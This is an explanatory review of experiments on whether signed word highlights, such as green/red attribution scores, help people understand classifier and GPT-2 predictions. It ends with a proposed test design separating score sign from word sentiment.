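The best evidence that signs help readers comes from experiments with fake hotel reviews. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers wrote the other half about imagined stays. A linear classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, told real reviews from fake ones with 87% accuracy. People without any help got 51.1% right, which is no better than guessing.

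The researchers then highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in each review. Some participants saw them all in one shade, and others saw darker shades of blue for larger weights. Both versions raised accuracy slightly, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Lai and Tan left out the signs of the weights because they could reveal the classifier's answer.

Showing the classifier's answer directly raised accuracy to 61.9%, or to 72.5% when the blue highlights were also shown. Part of the gain from the highlights seems to come from their mere presence. People followed the classifier's answer 78.7% of the time with the real highlights. With highlights on random words, they followed it 73.4% of the time, still significantly more often than with the answer alone.

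Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, put the signs back. Green words pointed towards a genuine review and red words towards a deceptive one, with darker shades for larger weights. All 480 participants first studied a list of guidelines and ten example reviews. Each then judged 20 reviews with one of six kinds of help, so there were 80 people per group:

| Help while judging the reviews | Result |
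|---|---|
| None | About 60% correct |
| Blue highlights without signs | No significant difference from no help |
| Green and red highlights | About 70% correct |
| Green and red highlights, plus the classifier's answer | No significant further gain |
| The same, plus the guidelines | No significant further gain |
| The same, plus a statement that the classifier is about 86% accurate | No significant further gain |

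The blue display and the green and red display both marked the ten words with the largest weights, so the gain of about ten points comes from showing the direction of each weight. This is strong evidence for displaying signs.

This result is weaker evidence that people understood the signs. In the review that gave the paper its title, seven of the ten highlighted words are red, including "Chicago", and three are green. A reader who goes with the more common colour will say "deceptive", as the classifier did. This could explain why stating the classifier's answer outright added so little. But people didn't follow the colours consistently, because always matching the classifier would have made them right about 86% of the time.

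The colours also happened to match their everyday associations. Red marked evidence for "deceptive", so people who read red as "supports this label" and people who read it as "something is wrong here" would give the same answers. The two readings lead to different answers when the explained output is the unwelcome one. If the target is "deceptive" and red marks negative scores, as in Captum's text display, a red word is evidence that the review is genuine.

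The task was also an easy case for reading signs, because each word had the same weight in every review and a word like "not" could not change the effect of "good". Participants still struggled in a preliminary study, in which Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering graduate students to think aloud while they judged reviews. All 12 who had studied example reviews were confused about why words had their colours, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Seven of the 12 mostly memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

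A plausible reason for the red "Chicago" is that people who imagine a hotel stay tend to mention the city, while real guests mention particular places. The highlights show the direction of the word's effect but not the reason for it. A reader who knew the reason could see where the pattern might fail, for example in a review of a New York hotel that compares it with one in Chicago.

A third experiment compared three kinds of highlights, again with 80 people per group. Signed weights from the linear classifier helped people most, followed by signed LIME scores from BERT, then unsigned attention weights from BERT. This order is consistent with signs being helpful, but attention and LIME also highlight different words, so comparing the blue and green-and-red displays is a better test of the effect of signs. BERT was more accurate than the linear classifier (90.9% versus 86.3%), but its highlights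 helped people less.

### Guessing what the model wrote

Yin and Neubig tested signed scores on a language model. They showed 10 graduate students in machine learning a text and two possible next words, such as "herself" and "himself", and asked which one GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. Some texts came with an explanation of the prediction, and others didn't. The researchers left out the gradient norm because it doesn't show direction.

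Each student judged 40 sentences for each of 10 word pairs, which makes 4,000 answers in total, or 800 for each of the five conditions. GPT-2 had chosen the correct word in exactly half of the sentences, so someone who always picked the correct word would score 50%.

| Explanation | All sentences | GPT-2 was right | GPT-2 was wrong | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
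| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

All four kinds of explanation did better than none, and the contrastive versions, which explain why the model chose one word over the other, did slightly better than the plain ones. But the largest gain over no explanation is only 4.2 points. With 800 answers per condition, the difference between two of these percentages has a standard error of about 2.4 points, even before allowing for differences between students.

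In the paper's analysis, which adjusts for differences between students and word pairs, contrastive scores beat plain scores by 1.5 points, at the edge of statistical significance. The gain in that analysis is significant only where GPT-2 was right, but the raw percentages improve mainly where it was wrong, so it's unclear where contrastive scores helped.

Students' accuracy on sentences where GPT-2 was wrong never rose above 52.3%, close to guessing, although negative scores should be most useful there. Suppose GPT-2 continued "Katherine can't help" with "himself". A good explanation of why it chose "himself" over "herself" would give "Katherine" a negative score, because the name counts against "himself". A student who saw this could work out that the model had made a mistake.

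The students may have ignored the negative scores, or the scores may have been wrong. The word that determines a pronoun's gender should get a clearly positive score, but in the paper's tests with known evidence on GPT-2, contrastive gradient × input gave it an average of −0.02. Contrastive erasure gave it +0.60, but helped the students no more than contrastive gradient × input did on the model's mistakes. This suggests that more accurate signs alone aren't enough, although only a few of the study's 20 word pairs involved gender.

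The students called contrastive erasure useful 64.9% of the time and plain erasure 46.5% of the time, but their accuracy with the two methods differed by only 1.5 percentage points. Asking users whether they find a signed display useful is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

### Reading direction from a chart

Some studies of other kinds of data have asked participants explicitly about direction. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) used five tools, including SHAP and LIME, to explain loan decisions to non-experts, and asked which factors pushed the model towards "YES" or "NO". The comprehension score combines this question with two others, about the decision itself and the most predictive feature, so it doesn't only measure how well people read signs. The experiments had 818 participants.

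Readers understood the charts better when the size of each contribution was explicit than when they had to infer it, which is a reason to print the score beside or behind a coloured word. SHAP's usual red for positive contributions may mislead readers of loan explanations, because a positive contribution normally pushes towards approval and red can suggest refusal.

Layout can also confuse readers. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) compared LIME and SHAP, and eight of the SHAP users found SHAP's charts very confusing. One complained of "too many bars and numbers" and found it tiring to work out how each feature affected each class. The eight also said the scale had misled them, because it changed between charts and features with tiny contributions could have long bars. Token highlights scaled to the largest score in each text can mislead readers in the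 same way.

Recent displays for generated text don't always show whether a score is positive or negative. FeatureSHAP, the tool in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), uses Shapley values to highlight the parts of a prompt that influenced generated code, with darker highlights for more influence. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues tested highlights in a fact-checking system with 406 participants. Yellow marked claims worth checking and cyan marked emotional language, so neither colour meant "for" or "against". Participants found the system's explanations useful and clear, but the explanations didn't consistently improve their judgements and sometimes made them overconfident.

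### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments asked people what would happen to the output if they deleted a word with a negative score, and none separated a negative score from negative sentiment. One experiment could do both by showing people signed leave-one-out scores for the label "Positive" and asking whether deleting a given word would make that label more or less likely. Leave-one-out scores measure exactly this effect, so every question would have a known answer.

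The words should cover all four combinations of score and tone:

| | The word sounds favourable | The word sounds unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Positive score | "great" in "a great film" | "bad" in "not bad" |
| Negative score | "good" in "not good" | "awful" in "an awful film" |

Someone who judges by tone alone would be right about "great" and "awful" and wrong about "bad" and "good". Their average accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing, so the researchers would need to report the four cells separately. Repeating the test with the two colours swapped would show how many of the errors come from the colours.
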